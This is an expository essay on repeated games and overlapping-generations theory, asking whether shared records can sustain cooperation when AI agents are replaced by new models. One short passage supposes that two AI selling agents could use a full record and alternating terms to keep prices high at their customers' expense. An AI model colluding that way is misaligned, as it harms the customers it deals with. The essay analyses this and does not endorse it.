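# Sustaining cooperation across replaced AI systems through shared records of past conduct

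## Repeated games, public records and the replacement of players

Game theorists explain cooperation between self-interested players mainly by repetition. A player who cheats today suffers for it when he meets the same partner tomorrow. This assumes that the players stay the same, which isn't true when companies retire AI models and move the agents built on them to newer ones, or when committee members serve fixed terms. Usually, though, the remaining people and systems can still consult some record, such as a log, a set of ratings or a file of minutes. The question is whether a shared record, which may contain errors, can sustain cooperation when the players keep changing.

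One example is the small shop that an AI agent named Claudius ran in the lunchroom of Anthropic's San Francisco office, described in the company's *Project Vend* (2025). Claudius started on the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 and lost money, partly because staff goaded it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost. Anthropic then moved the agent to Sonnet 4.0 and later to Sonnet 4.5, rewrote its instructions and gave it new tools, including a database of customers and orders. Throughout, the agent kept the name Claudius and kept selling to Anthropic's staff. Anthropic has since retired all three models from its own platforms, the last on 30 November 2026, according to the dates in its *Model deprecations*.

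Suppose one customer had paid the shop in advance for months and had always received the goods. Should that customer still pay in advance after the shop switches to a new model? The shopkeeper has the same name and order book, but different software now decides what to do with the money. The same doubt arises on the shop's side, where the new model reads a file on the customer that its predecessor compiled.

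### The prisoner's dilemma and the last round

The standard model of the customer's problem is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without knowing what the other will choose. In the notation of Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, a survey of the theory, the payoffs are as follows, with the first player's payoff given first:

| | Other plays C | Other plays D |
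|---|---|---|
| **Plays C** | 1, 1 | −*l*, 1 + *g* |
| **Plays D** | 1 + *g*, −*l* | 0, 0 |

The extra gain from cheating a cooperator, *g*, and the loss from being cheated, *l*, are both positive. Wolitzky also requires that *g* be smaller than 1 + *l*, so two players do better by always cooperating than by taking turns exploiting each other. If the game is played only once, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Defecting yields 1 + *g* instead of 1 against a cooperator, and 0 instead of −*l* against a defector. Both players therefore defect and get 0, although each would get 1 if both cooperated.

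Repeating this single round, the stage game, does not help if the players know when they will stop. If they will play ten rounds, both defect in the tenth because nothing follows it. Both can foresee this, so good conduct in the ninth round earns no reward in the tenth, and they defect in the ninth as well. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. An announced retirement date looks like such a last round. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and OpenAI gave notice on 1 October 2026 that it would shut down GPT-5.1 on 1 April 2027. How far the comparison holds depends on who the player is. A model that cared only about its own term would have a known last round, but the company that operates the agent would expect to go on trading long after the model's retirement.

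With no known end, the threat of lost cooperation can outweigh the temptation. Let *δ*, the discount factor, be the value today of one unit of payoff in the next round. It lies between 0 and 1, and it falls if a player is impatient or may not be there to collect. Suppose both players follow grim trigger, the rule of cooperating until any defection is recorded and defecting for ever after. A player who cheats gains *g* once and then loses 1 in every later round, a loss worth *δ* + *δ*² + *δ*³ and so on, or *δ*/(1 − *δ*) in all. Cooperation pays as long as

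*g* ≤ *δ*/(1 − *δ*).

A player who is perfectly patient but has a 10 per cent chance of leaving after each round has a *δ* of 0.9. He will cooperate for any *g* up to 9, so the mere possibility of leaving does little harm to cooperation.

A different problem arises when a player's partner may leave. If the partner's replacement knows nothing of the past, he cannot punish earlier cheating, so a player who expects this can cheat and wait for the only witness to leave. A record can replace the lost memory, because the newcomer can look up what happened before he arrived.

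Grim trigger is one of many possible arrangements. A folk theorem proves that patient players can sustain almost any outcome that gives each player more than he could secure alone. In the version Wolitzky presents, every player sees every action, and "sustain" means that the strategies form an equilibrium, so no player gains by changing his strategy while the others keep theirs. In the prisoner's dilemma a player can always secure 0 by defecting, so the theorem covers full cooperation and also many unequal outcomes in which one player gives more than the other. Permanent defection is an equilibrium too. The theorem therefore establishes that cooperation is possible, but not that real players will settle on it.

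### A chain of players who each move once

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma each player has some future of his own to lose. A second game removes even that. Offerman, Potters and Verbon (1998), in *Cooperation in An Overlapping Generations Experiment*, took its structure from a model of pensions that the economist Peter Hammond published in 1975. Players move one after another in a line. Each makes a single choice, A or B, and his payoff depends on that choice and on the choice of his successor, the player who moves next:

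| | Successor plays A | Successor plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Plays A** | 50 | 15 |
| **Plays B** | 70 | 30 |

In pension terms, choosing A means paying to support the generation that has just retired, in the hope that the next generation will do the same. If the successor's choice is unrelated to his own, a player should choose B, because he gets 70 rather than 50 if the successor chooses A, and 30 rather than 15 if the successor chooses B. But if everyone reasons this way, each player gets 30, when each would have got 50 if all had chosen A.

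Grim trigger can sustain cooperation here as well. Suppose each player chooses A if everyone before him chose A, and B otherwise. A player who sees only A's before him gets 50 if he chooses A and 30 if he chooses B, since the next player would then choose B too, so he chooses A. Offerman and colleagues point out that this requires each player to know all earlier choices and the line of players to have no end. A player who knew that nobody would follow him could expect no reward for choosing A, and the last-round argument would then apply to each earlier player in turn.

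The line of players need not be infinite, but each player must be unsure whether they are last. In a laboratory version of the game, a lottery after each move gave a 90 per cent chance of one more player, and the last player received a fixed 40. A player who trusts the others to follow grim trigger then expects 49 from A and 31 from B.

Each player in this chain moves only once, so no one meets the same partner again or has a chance to repair a bad reputation. The only incentive to cooperate comes from the record and from successors who act on it. This makes the chain the purest model of cooperation under replacement, but also an extreme one, since most AI agents and committee members make more than one move.

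### How players get replaced

Most real arrangements lie between the two games. They have lasting positions, or seats, such as shopkeeper, supplier or inspector, that one player after another fills. What a record can do depends greatly on how players replace one another in these seats.

Sometimes all the players leave at once. This is more likely with AI systems than with people, because one model can act as several players. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) observes that AI systems are easy to copy, and developers can spread the cost of training one over millions of copies. At the shop in San Francisco, Anthropic gave Claudius a manager, an agent named Seymour Cash, which ran on the same underlying model. Retiring that model would remove both players on the same day, and if players know the date in advance, they all face the same last round.

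In other cases players leave one at a time, and each newcomer overlaps with some who were there before. Committees with staggered terms work this way, and so would a group of agents built on different models, since models retire at different times. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, is due to retire on 22 January 2027, more than two months before GPT-5.1. When one player reaches the last round, others still have future payoffs to protect and can reward or punish that player until the end. Economists model such groups as overlapping-generations games and have proved separate folk theorems for them.

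The most awkward case is a system that changes without notice while keeping its name. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, had language models from five providers decide whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in details such as name and university, and repeated the test over 13 months. Of the four models tested in September 2025, providers had retired two a year later, and a third was no longer available by the same route. The fourth was still available under its old identifier, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk to about four fifths of what it had been. Facchini separates two causes. In version drift, the model stays the same but the provider changes how it runs, for instance through new safety filters or default settings. In product drift, the provider puts another model behind the same name. In both cases the user sees the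 same name, and nothing in the response reveals the change.

Such changes are not rare. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, traced the identifier "deepseek-chat", from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, through ten releases in nineteen months. DeepSeek listed the releases in its public notes, so a careful partner could have followed them there, though not from the name alone. None of the nine developers in their sample gave outsiders a way to verify that the system they were using was the one described in the published safety tests. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 access points for language models with hourly requests for more than four months, comparing the probabilities that the models assigned to possible next words, and found 37 suspected changes at 29 of the access points. These changes were inferred statistically, and two of the providers declined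 to give details when asked about them.

A partner who knows that a player has been replaced can at least ask whether the old record still applies. If the replacement is hidden, the partner sees a single continuous record that mixes the conduct of two different players.

### What the other players can see

The records discussed so far have been complete and correct. Game theorists call whatever players learn about one another's actions monitoring. Monitoring is public when everyone sees the same report. It is perfect if the report always matches what the players did, and imperfect if the report can be wrong. Monitoring is private when each player sees only their own dealings, so no shared record exists.

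eBay's ratings are a familiar example of imperfect public monitoring. Anyone can read them, but they depend on buyers' willingness to complain. When buyers and sellers could rate each other, sellers often posted their ratings shortly after the buyer's, especially when both were negative, which researchers took as evidence of retaliation. In 2008 eBay stopped sellers from rating buyers in this way, probably because of that concern, as Wolitzky recounts.

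Cooperation can survive errors in a public record. Under grim trigger, a single false report of defection would end it for good, but players can use more forgiving rules, and a folk theorem also holds for imperfect public monitoring. The theorem requires reports that let players, over time, detect a departure from the agreed conduct and identify who departed. The reports can be very noisy, because a patient player will respond to even a slight change in the odds of a large future loss. But noisier reports require more patience, which is a serious problem for players with short terms because they have less future to lose.

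Cooperation is even harder to sustain in large groups. When many players share one noisy overall measure, such as the level of pollution in a lake, each player has almost no effect on it and can cheat almost unnoticed. Results of this type are called anti-folk theorems. They show that cooperation cannot be sustained under stated limits, usually on information. A record with a separate entry for each player avoids much of this problem.

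### What changes in an AI agent, and what lasts

It is clear when one human official has replaced another, but less clear with an AI agent, because its operator can replace its parts separately. The model's weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine how it responds to input. The system prompt contains the operator's standing instructions. Tools let the agent search, send messages or take payments, and its memory stores notes and past conversations. Anthropic changed the weights, the prompt and the tools between the first and second phases of the shop. Any of these changes can alter the agent's conduct. After Claudius got its manager, it gave about 80 per cent fewer discounts, although Anthropic doubted that the manager had helped the business much.

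Memory often survives a change of model. According to OpenAI's *What to expect when models change*, ChatGPT users' earlier conversations and the background they have shared can carry over to newer models, though tone or style may change. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, define an agent as an identity file, a memory and a body of code, which includes its prompts and tools. They treat the model, the host computer and the chat account as replaceable, so the agent survives migration to a new model. They moved a working agent from OpenAI's Codex to Claude with its identity, memory and task history intact.

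The definition settles which agent a record belongs to if there is only one copy of the agent. If someone copies the files to two servers, both copies carry the same identifier, so Zhao and Zhao add a rule about which copy has authority to act. They do not claim that the agent behaves the same after a move, which is what the customer who pays in advance cares about. An inherited memory may also go unused. In a separate test, reported in *Identity Is More Than Recall*, Zhao and Zhao (2026) gave agents invented identities, each with a named predecessor. The agents named the predecessor in all 48 cases when asked directly, but mentioned it in one when asked to describe themselves and where they came from.

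Other things outside the agent also last when its model is replaced. The new model can take over the account that partners recognize. The developer usually remains, and may have trained both models. A log held by a platform or a trading partner survives whatever the operator does to the agent's own memory. The retired weights may also survive, since Anthropic has committed to preserving them for the long term. But a model cannot be held accountable for its past conduct while it is in storage.

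Hammond and colleagues list difficulty in forming credible commitments, trust or reputation among the main sources of risk when AI agents interact. Four views are relevant to whether records can ease that difficulty when the agents keep being replaced. The first, from the theory of overlapping generations, is that players can sustain cooperation if their terms are staggered and the full history is public. The second, from the same theory, is that cooperation breaks down when players see only a short stretch of the past, or learn of it from others who may misreport it. Third, economists who study reputation have argued that a good name can be an asset in itself, which successive holders have reason to maintain. The fourth view, argued recently in *Tempting the Agent* (2026), is more sceptical. It holds that reputation alone may fail to discipline AI agents, because whoever controls one can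 easily abandon a bad identity and start again under a new one.

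## The view that overlapping terms and a full public history are enough

When the members of an organization leave at different times, those who stay can treat a retiring member well until he leaves, in return for good conduct. Future members later make up for this sacrifice by doing the same for them. Since the 1970s economists have used this chain of obligations to show that cooperation can continue indefinitely even when every member leaves on a known date. The main condition is that newcomers know what happened before they arrived.

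### Two seats with alternating replacement

Suppose a game has two seats, and each player holds one for 20 rounds. One player retires every ten rounds, alternating between the seats, so each player spends his first ten rounds with an older partner and his last ten with a younger one. In each round they play the prisoner's dilemma with *g* and *l* both equal to 1. A player gets 1 if both cooperate, 2 if he alone defects, −1 if he alone cooperates and 0 if both defect. Payoffs are not discounted.

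The players cannot agree to cooperate in every round, because a retiring player gains 1 by defecting in his last round and nobody can punish him afterwards. Under a workable agreement, both players cooperate, except that the older one may defect in his last round while the younger one still cooperates. If anyone breaks this agreement, the players in both seats defect until the offender retires, and then cooperation resumes.

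A player who keeps to this gets 1 in eighteen rounds, −1 in the round when his partner retires and 2 in his own last round. His total for the term is 19, or 2*T* − 1, where *T* is the number of rounds in an overlap. The table shows his total from a given round to the end of his term if he complies and if he defects out of turn.

| Round of his term | Complies | Defects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (arrives) | 19 | 2 |
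| 9 | 11 | 2 |
| 10 (partner retires) | 10 | 0 |
| 11 (new partner arrives) | 11 | 2 |
| 19 | 3 | 2 |

He never gains by cheating. The margin is smallest in round 19, when cooperating earns him 1 and then the gift of 2, while defecting earns him 2 immediately but forfeits the gift. If he expected no gift, he would defect in round 19 as well.

### The act that only the record can punish

The gift is the weak point. In round 10 the younger player has to accept −1 when he could get 0 by defecting, and the partner he would injure leaves at the end of that round and so cannot retaliate. Only the newcomer, who was not there, can punish this breach, whereas the victim of any other breach plays at least one more round with the offender.

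If the newcomer knows what happened in round 10, he defects for the next ten rounds against a younger player who refused to give the gift. The younger player therefore gets 10 if he gives the gift and 0 if he refuses, so he gives it. If the newcomer does not know, he cooperates either way. The younger player then gets 0 in round 10 by refusing, 9 over the next nine rounds and 2 at the end. That total of 11 is more than the 10 he gets by giving the gift, so he refuses.

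An older player who expects no gift has nothing to lose by defecting in round 19, so his partner foresees this and defects too. The last-round argument then applies to the rest of the overlap. If newcomers never learn anything about the past, both players defect throughout.

A single missing round would do less harm, provided everyone knew it would be missing. The players could move the gift one round earlier and both defect in the final, unrecorded round. The payoff for a term would then be 17 instead of 19.

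The scheme fails if both players are replaced at the same time, even if the record is perfect. Suppose both retire after round 20. Neither has a reason to give the other a gift in that round, since no later partner will be there to reward it. Both therefore defect, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so the payoff for the whole term is 0. Their successors can read the full record, but they can't help or hurt players who have already left. Two agents that run on one model, like the shopkeeper and its manager in Anthropic's shop, could be replaced together in this way.

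### From pensions to a folk theorem

With overlaps of one round, a player makes the gift in his first round and receives it in his second. He gets −1 and then 2, which is better than the 0 he would get if nobody gave. This is essentially the pension game in Peter Hammond's *Charity: Altruism or Cooperative Egoism?* (1975).

Longer overlaps let players sustain costlier gifts. In the two-seat game, a player who makes the gift loses *l*, then gets 1 in each of *T* − 1 rounds and finally 1 + *g*. He complies as long as

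*T* + *g* ≥ *l*.

If being cheated meant a loss of 15 instead of 1, an overlap of ten rounds would be too short, because *T* + *g* would be only 11. An overlap of 20 rounds would be enough.

Cremer's *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations* (1986) applied the idea to careers. He argued that members who will leave an organization have different incentives if the organization itself has no end, and that it can be best to give the youngest workers the hardest tasks. Dickson and Shepsle's *Working and Shirking* restates his result for a group whose members each decide every round whether to work for the common good. For example, a group of ten might have five cohorts of two, with each member staying for five rounds. Working reduces a member's payoff by 6 and adds 1 to everyone's, including his own. A member who works alone has a net loss of 5, but if all ten work, each has a net gain of 4.

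Nobody will work in his fifth and last round, but the other four cohorts can still keep working. Each member then receives 8 per round. A worker keeps 2 after the cost of his effort, and a member in his last round keeps all 8, so a member gets 16 over five rounds. Suppose any unexcused shirking ends all work for good. A member who shirks in his fourth round gets 7 and then nothing, while one who works gets 2 and then 8. The senior members' privileges make the junior members' work worthwhile, much as the parting gift does in the two-seat game.

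Salant (1991) brought the subject into the general theory of repeated games with *A repeated game with finitely lived overlapping generations of players*. Kandori (1992) proved the broadest early result, a folk theorem, in *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players*. If terms and overlaps are long enough, players can sustain approximately any outcome that benefits them all. The theorem covers every stage game, unlike the usual folk theorems for permanent players.

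The reason is how he rewards the players who punish. In the prisoner's dilemma punishment is easy, since each player's best reply to defection is to defect. In other games the punishers have to hurt themselves. For example, if three agents share a machine, the only way to punish one might be to switch the machine off for all three. The two punishers will want to switch it back on too early unless they can expect a reward for waiting. But if the three always gain and lose together, any reward for the punishers also rewards the offender, which cancels the punishment. Theorists of ordinary repeated games usually avoid the problem by assuming that players' interests differ enough for the group to reward one without rewarding another.

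Kandori does not need that assumption because his players punish the offender until he retires, and only then move to an outcome that rewards those who punished him. The offender therefore gets no share of the reward. For this to work, the remaining players must know long afterward who punished and who failed to, so the record must be kept after the offender retires.

Smith (1992), in *Folk theorems in overlapping generations games*, proved further versions that relate patience to the length of terms in different ways. In one, the length of the players' terms is fixed first, and the players must then be patient enough for terms of that length. In another, he chooses the length of terms and the level of patience together.

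Kandori and Smith assumed that players could see the odds with which others randomize. This matters when a punishment requires unpredictable behaviour, such as inspecting half of all deliveries at random. A log would show which deliveries an inspector checked, but not whether he chose them at random. Gossner (1996), in *Overlapping Generation Games with Mixed Strategies*, proved the folk theorem when only the acts themselves are public. His players apply a statistical test to each punisher's acts, and only punishers who pass receive a reward at the end of their terms.

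### Trading favours between young and old

The most recent of these theorems shows that players can get higher payoffs than the earlier ones implied were possible. In the two-seat game, a player can average at most 1.5 over many rounds if his partner is to average at least 0. He gets this when his partner always cooperates and he defects every second round. The two players cannot both average 1.5 over the same rounds, because their payoffs in any round add up to at most 2.

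Morooka (2022), in *A New Folk Theorem in OLG Games* (OLG stands for overlapping generations), proved that each player can nevertheless come close to 1.5 over his own term if players discount the future and terms are long enough. The proof relies on rewarding each player early. A newcomer gets nearly 1.5 a round while his older partner gets little more than 0. Once the newcomer becomes the older player, he accepts the same low payoff while his successor gets the high one. Shortly before he retires, he receives a run of rounds at the highest payoff, 2, which gives him a reason not to cheat at the end.

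Discounting makes the exchange attractive to a player who is just starting. With a discount factor of 0.99 and overlaps of 500 rounds, the second half of a term carries less than 1 per cent of the weight in a newcomer's lifetime average, so he cares little about what happens to him then. His older partner cares a great deal about getting a run of good rounds soon. If the younger player refuses to provide it, the others wait until the older one has gone and then treat the offender worse for a time. The older player's replacement must therefore know about a refusal that happened before he arrived, so this arrangement again depends on newcomers knowing the past.

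Kim and Morooka (2024), in *Characterizing the Feasible Payoff Set of OLG Repeated Games*, explain that the extra payoff arises because players of different ages attach different weights to the same round, even though all players have the same discount factor. One player's loss can therefore be smaller than another's gain. Longer terms increase the scope for such trades, while greater patience reduces it. With no discounting, the advantage disappears.

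The gain depends on valuing a term from its first day, with later rounds discounted. Without discounting, a life that brings 1.5 a round in its first half and almost nothing in its second averages about 0.75, less than the 1 from steady cooperation. A player halfway through would prefer to switch to steady cooperation, and only the threat of punishment keeps him to the agreed pattern. The gain is also limited, because Morooka shows that if each generation repeats the same pattern of play, no equilibrium can give a player more than the best average he could have while everyone else gets at least what they could secure alone.

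The theorems thus differ in what they ask of terms and patience, but much less in what they ask of the record:

| Result | Terms | Patience | What players know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammond | Two rounds, one spent with each neighbour in the chain | Set by how players value early and late payoffs | All earlier gifts |
| Cremer | A fixed number of rounds, with a new cohort in each | No discounting | All past acts |
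| Kandori | Long, with long overlaps | No discounting, or very little | All past acts, and the odds behind random ones |
| Smith | Long | Fixed after the length of terms, or together with it | The same as in Kandori's theorem |
| Morooka | Long enough for the given discount factor | Some discounting, fixed before the length of terms | All past acts |

All five results assume that monitoring is perfect and that newcomers know the history as well as those who lived through it. In all five, the record is free to read and nobody has to wonder whether an interested party has edited it.

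### Good and bad agreements

Even if all these conditions hold, a folk theorem does not determine which equilibrium the players reach, and they may settle on a poor one. In the group of ten, members can sustain work in four rounds of a five-round term, which brings each member 16 over the term. They can also sustain work in three rounds, two, one or none, which brings each member 12, 8, 4 or 0.

The timing of work can vary too. Dickson and Shepsle describe equilibria in which newcomers start with a period of idleness, and others in which members take sabbaticals in mid-career. They prove that for any equilibrium in which newcomers start idle, there is another in which the work comes at the start, and every member would prefer this one on the day he joined. A group in the worse equilibrium may still stay there, because no member can do better by changing only his own conduct.

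Dickson and Shepsle suggest that groups might choose among the equilibria by voting. But members' preferences change as they age. In the group of ten, someone entering his fourth round would get 12 from then on under a rule of three working rounds, and only 10 under a rule of four. The newest members prefer the rule of four because it pays most over a whole term. Those in their last round also prefer it, because they benefit from others' work and do none themselves. So a vote won't necessarily produce the rule that is best over a whole term.

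Some equilibria are plainly unfair. Kandori's theorem also covers an arrangement in which every holder of one seat gets almost 1.5 a round and every holder of the other gets barely more than 0. A player in the worse seat accepts this because the punishment for refusing would leave him with nothing. Cooperation can also harm outsiders. Two agents that sell the same goods could use alternating terms and a full record to keep prices high at their customers' expense.

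A few reliably honest players may not be enough to lead a group to a good equilibrium. Li and Lukyanov (2025), in *Intergroup cooperation and reputation for honesty in an OLG framework*, studied a game in which each player lives for two rounds and meets a different partner in each. A public mark identifies anyone who has defected against a cooperating partner, and a known share of players are honest by nature and cooperate with everyone who has no mark. When the gain from defection is moderate, there is one equilibrium, and a larger share of honest players increases cooperation, but when the gain is large, there can be several equilibria, and a larger share can reduce cooperation.

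People also don't reliably reach the cooperative equilibrium in the laboratory. Offerman and colleagues' subjects failed to take advantage of the links between generations, and *An experiment on cooperation in ongoing organizations* (2018) provides at best weak evidence that staggered replacement helps.

### The option of starting afresh

Prescott and Ríos-Rull (2000), in *On the Equilibrium Concept for Overlapping Generations Organizations*, doubt that rational players would keep to many of these equilibria. In their version of Hammond's game, each player has 3 units of a good when young and 1 when old, and the young may give some to the old. A player's satisfaction is the sum of the logarithms of what he consumes in the two periods, so he ranks outcomes by the product of the two amounts. Without gifts, that product is 3 × 1 = 3.

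| Gift from each young player | Product for the first old player | Product for everyone later |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 |

All three lines are equilibria if players know the full history and stop giving once anyone has broken the pattern. With a gift of 2, every generation after the first keeps up the arrangement but is no better off than it would be without one. A gift of 1 looks much more sensible, since everybody gains, though the first old player gains most because he received a gift and never made one.

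Prescott and Ríos-Rull ask why a later player should accept 4 when the founder had 6. A young player could refuse to support the old, announce a new scheme and ask the next generation to begin it by supporting him. If the founder could reasonably expect the young to accept such a proposal, so can this player, because the next generation faces the same choice that the first one did. Prescott and Ríos-Rull conclude that in a true equilibrium no generation may do worse than the founders did in the same situation. Gifts of 1 and 2 both fail this test.

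The objection applies to the two-seat game as well. In round 10 the younger player could refuse the parting gift and tell the newcomer that a new agreement starts in the next round. If the newcomer agrees, the refusal earns the younger player 11 instead of 10, the same as if the newcomer had never heard of it. A full record doesn't deter the refusal if the newcomer prefers to forgive it, and he has reason to. The offence was against somebody he never met, and punishing it would mean ten rounds of mutual defection, which bring him 0, while ten rounds under a new agreement would bring him 8.

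Prescott and Ríos-Rull's own solution is to start with a small gift and raise it over time. The first gift is 1/3, the second 1/2, the third 3/5, and so on towards 1. Every generation, including the founders, then reaches a product of 4. Nobody gains by starting again, because a new founder would also have to begin with a gift of 1/3. Later generations do as well as they would with a constant gift of 1, and only the founder's windfall disappears. The objection therefore rules out agreements that favour the founders, but not cooperation between generations.

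Defenders of the folk theorems can reply that a restart undermines itself. The player who proposes one has just refused to honour an obligation to his predecessor, yet he relies on his successor to honour the same kind of obligation to him. If newcomers accept one restart, they have good reason to expect more. Nobody would then make the parting gift, and the player who restarted would gain nothing. On this view, the record shows a relevant difference between the founder, who broke no agreement, and the imitator, who did. Prescott and Ríos-Rull would answer that the two differ only in their pasts, and that players with the same choices ahead of them should expect the same treatment. The disagreement is over whether history may matter to rational players when it has changed nothing else.

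A stronger reply is that starting again usually costs something. Prescott and Ríos-Rull cite work by Engineer, Esteban and Sákovics (1997) in which gifts between generations need institutions that are expensive to change, and the first generation may find it worthwhile to build them. They object that the work does not model the institutions explicitly. The cost need not be large to prevent a restart. In the two-seat game, the older player gains only 1 by restarting, so he would be deterred if setting up a new agreement cost him more than 1.

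Prescott and Ríos-Rull's analysis also shows how founders can keep their advantage. If the first generation owns an asset that later ones cannot copy, the constant gift of 1 passes their test, even if the asset yields nothing. Each generation buys the asset from the one before, and a player who walked away would have nothing to sell when he was old. A record could work similarly if partners trusted only the original and a rival group could not produce another like it. If anyone can set up a new record that partners accept just as readily, the objection applies again.

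Some evidence also suggests that real groups can settle on a cooperative arrangement without a theorist to choose it for them. Kandori and Obayashi (2014), in *On the Mechanics of Human Cooperation*, studied a Japanese community union, a type of labour union that workers join individually. Its founders needed members to help one another but did not know how such help could last as members came and went. The union nevertheless resolved about 3,000 labour disputes and gave rise to other unions. Kandori and Obayashi identify an equilibrium that could explain this, with a code of conduct that members could have reached by simple reasoning. One successful union cannot show how often groups fail to find such a code. The case also fits poorly with the demand for a full public history, because members could observe very little of what the others did.

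## The view that short or second-hand histories undo cooperation

The Japanese union lasted although its members saw little of one another's conduct. This seems surprising given a second body of theory, which also covers players who serve limited terms but does not assume that newcomers know the whole past. In these models, newcomers see only the last few rounds or depend on what a predecessor chooses to tell them. Cooperation then often collapses, even among patient players whose records contain no errors.

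### A chain of players with short memories

In the chain game, a player gets 50 if he and his successor both choose A, and 30 if both choose B. He gets 70 if he chooses B and his successor chooses A, and 15 if he chooses A and his successor chooses B.

If every player can see all earlier choices, then under grim trigger A is worth 50 and B only 30, provided the successor punishes a B. The successor has good reason to punish, because everyone who moves later will also see the earlier B and choose B in response. The successor therefore gets 30 by punishing and only 15 by forgiving.

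Suppose each player sees only his predecessor's choice, and the rule is to copy it. After an A, the rule is worth following, since A brings 50 and B brings 30. After a B, it isn't worth following, because a player who punishes with a B looks like a cheat to his successor, who copies him. If he forgives instead, his successor sees only an A and answers with A.

| What players see, and their rule | Payoff from punishing a B | Payoff from forgiving it |
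|---|---|---|
| All earlier choices, grim trigger | 30 | 15 |
| The last choice only, copying it | 30 | 50 |

So nobody punishes, and a player who expects to be forgiven chooses B, which gives him 70 instead of 50. Offerman and colleagues cited this flaw as a reason they recommended grim trigger to their subjects instead of the copying rule.

No other rule does better, unless players randomize. A player's payoff depends only on his own choice and his successor's, and the successor cannot see anything before the player's choice. The player's best choice is therefore the same whether his predecessor chose A or B. So no player's choice depends on the record, nobody gains by choosing A, and everyone ends up with 30.

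Letting players see further into the past does not help. If each player sees the last ten choices, the next player will not see the oldest of them. That choice cannot affect the next player's response, so the current player has no reason to act on it. Once everybody ignores the tenth choice back, the same argument applies to the ninth, and eventually to all ten. A platform that deleted its logs after 90 days would create this problem for players who move in turn, however thorough the logs were.

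Players might try to excuse those who punish. Two of the 77 people in Offerman and colleagues' experiment wrote such a rule, under which a player chooses B after a cheat but not after someone who has just punished a cheat. The player counts the unbroken run of B's before his turn and chooses B only if the number is odd. The rule works well with a full history, because the next player excuses the punisher, who gets 70. But a player who can see only the last ten choices, all of them B's, cannot tell whether the full run has an odd or even number of B's.

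### Cooperation by coin toss

Bhaskar (1998), in *Informational Constraints and the Overlapping Generations Model*, studied the problem in Paul Samuelson's model of transfers between generations, which is similar to the pension game. He found that even mild limits on players' knowledge of the past prevent transfers unless players randomize, in which case transfers are possible even when players know very little.

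In the chain game, suppose each successor answers A with A, but answers B by tossing a coin to choose between A and B. A player who chooses A gets 50. One who chooses B gets 70 or 30 with equal odds, which also averages 50. Since the two choices are worth the same to him, he is willing to choose A after an A and to toss a coin after a B, which is what his predecessor needs him to do. Everyone then chooses A, and each player needs to see only the previous move.

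The arrangement depends on an exact tie, and almost anything can break it. One player may find A slightly cheaper than usual, while another finds it slightly dearer, and only the player himself knows this. With nothing else to separate the choices, he follows his private reason. But that reason has nothing to do with his predecessor's conduct, so he is as likely to choose A after a B as after an A. Call this probability *p*. His predecessor then expects 15 + 35*p* from choosing A and 30 + 40*p* from choosing B, so B is better by

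15 + 5*p*.

Unless the private reasons are worth at least 15, every player chooses B.

The economist John Harsanyi had used small private differences of this kind in 1973 to explain why people appear to randomize. Each person looks unpredictable to others because he is responding to his own private circumstances. Theorists call an equilibrium purifiable if it survives when they add such differences to the game. Bhaskar showed that the cooperative equilibria in his model do not survive, and that the only rational outcome is no transfer.

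How much this matters depends on how strictly players follow their own interests. The case for the test is that any model only approximates reality, so players always have some private information about their payoffs. But a player who followed the coin toss despite a private reason to do otherwise would lose very little, so even a mild preference for following the agreed rule could save the arrangement, provided it outweighed the private differences in payoffs.

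*A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Sequential Games with Finite Social Memory* (Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris, 2013) extended the result to a wide range of games in which players move one at a time. In these games, all players except possibly one have limited lives and cannot see far into the past. The only purifiable equilibria are those in which players ignore past events that no longer affect anyone's payoffs.

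The exception for one player is relevant to AI because a developer or platform may outlast all its partners. Bhaskar and colleagues' example is a chain store that faces a series of potential rivals, each of which sees only what happened in the previous round. Suppose rivals stay out unless the store gave way in that round. A patient store would then fight any rival that entered. But a rival that knew this would stay out even if the store had just given way, so it would not follow the rule. Randomizing can again deter rivals, but small private differences again prevent this. Every rival then enters, and the store always gives way. The store's complete memory does not help it, because its rivals see only the previous round.

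### When a short record is enough

These failures do not extend to every game. Yoon (2001), in *An Anti-folk Theorem in Overlapping Generations Games with Limited Observability*, proved that players cannot sustain cooperation when new entrants see only recent history, but his proof covers only certain classes of games. Bhaskar and colleagues' result does not hold when players move at the same time.

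Two permanent players of the prisoner's dilemma can sustain cooperation with a memory of one round if each cooperates only when both cooperated in the previous round. After a defection, each expects the other to defect in the same round as he does, so defecting is his best reply. He needs no future reward for punishing, and a small private difference will not change his choice.

A short history does undermine cooperation in the two-seat game from the previous section. Both players choose at once in every round, but the older player defects in his last round whatever happens, so the only real decision in that round is whether the younger player gives him the parting gift. Suppose the newcomer sees only that round. If the older player cheats in round 19 of his term, the younger should withhold the gift. But the newcomer would take this for an unprovoked refusal and defect against the younger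 player for ten rounds. Giving the gift is worth 10 to the younger player and withholding it is worth 0, so he gives it even to a cheat. Cheating therefore earns the older player 4 over his last two rounds instead of 3, and he cheats. Preventing this would require the newcomer to see why the younger player withheld the gift.

A record with less detail can sometimes support more cooperation. Bhaskar and colleagues give an example that also works with the payoffs of the chain game. Each player sees only how many of the last two choices were A, and chooses A if both were and B otherwise. After two A's, choosing A brings 50 and choosing B brings 30.

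After someone cheats, the next player sees a count of one and does not know which of the two choices was the B. Most likely his immediate predecessor cheated, because otherwise two players must have broken the rule, one by cheating and the next by failing to punish him. If the predecessor cheated, the successor will see a count of at most one and choose B whatever the current player does. Punishing then brings 30 and forgiving brings 15, so punishment no longer depends on an exact tie.

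The scheme would fail if players could see the order of the two choices. A player who saw a B followed by an A would choose A, to leave two A's for his successor, so the player before him could safely forgive the B. The count prevents this by hiding which choice was more recent. Under the scheme, a single B, even a mistaken one, also ends cooperation for good.

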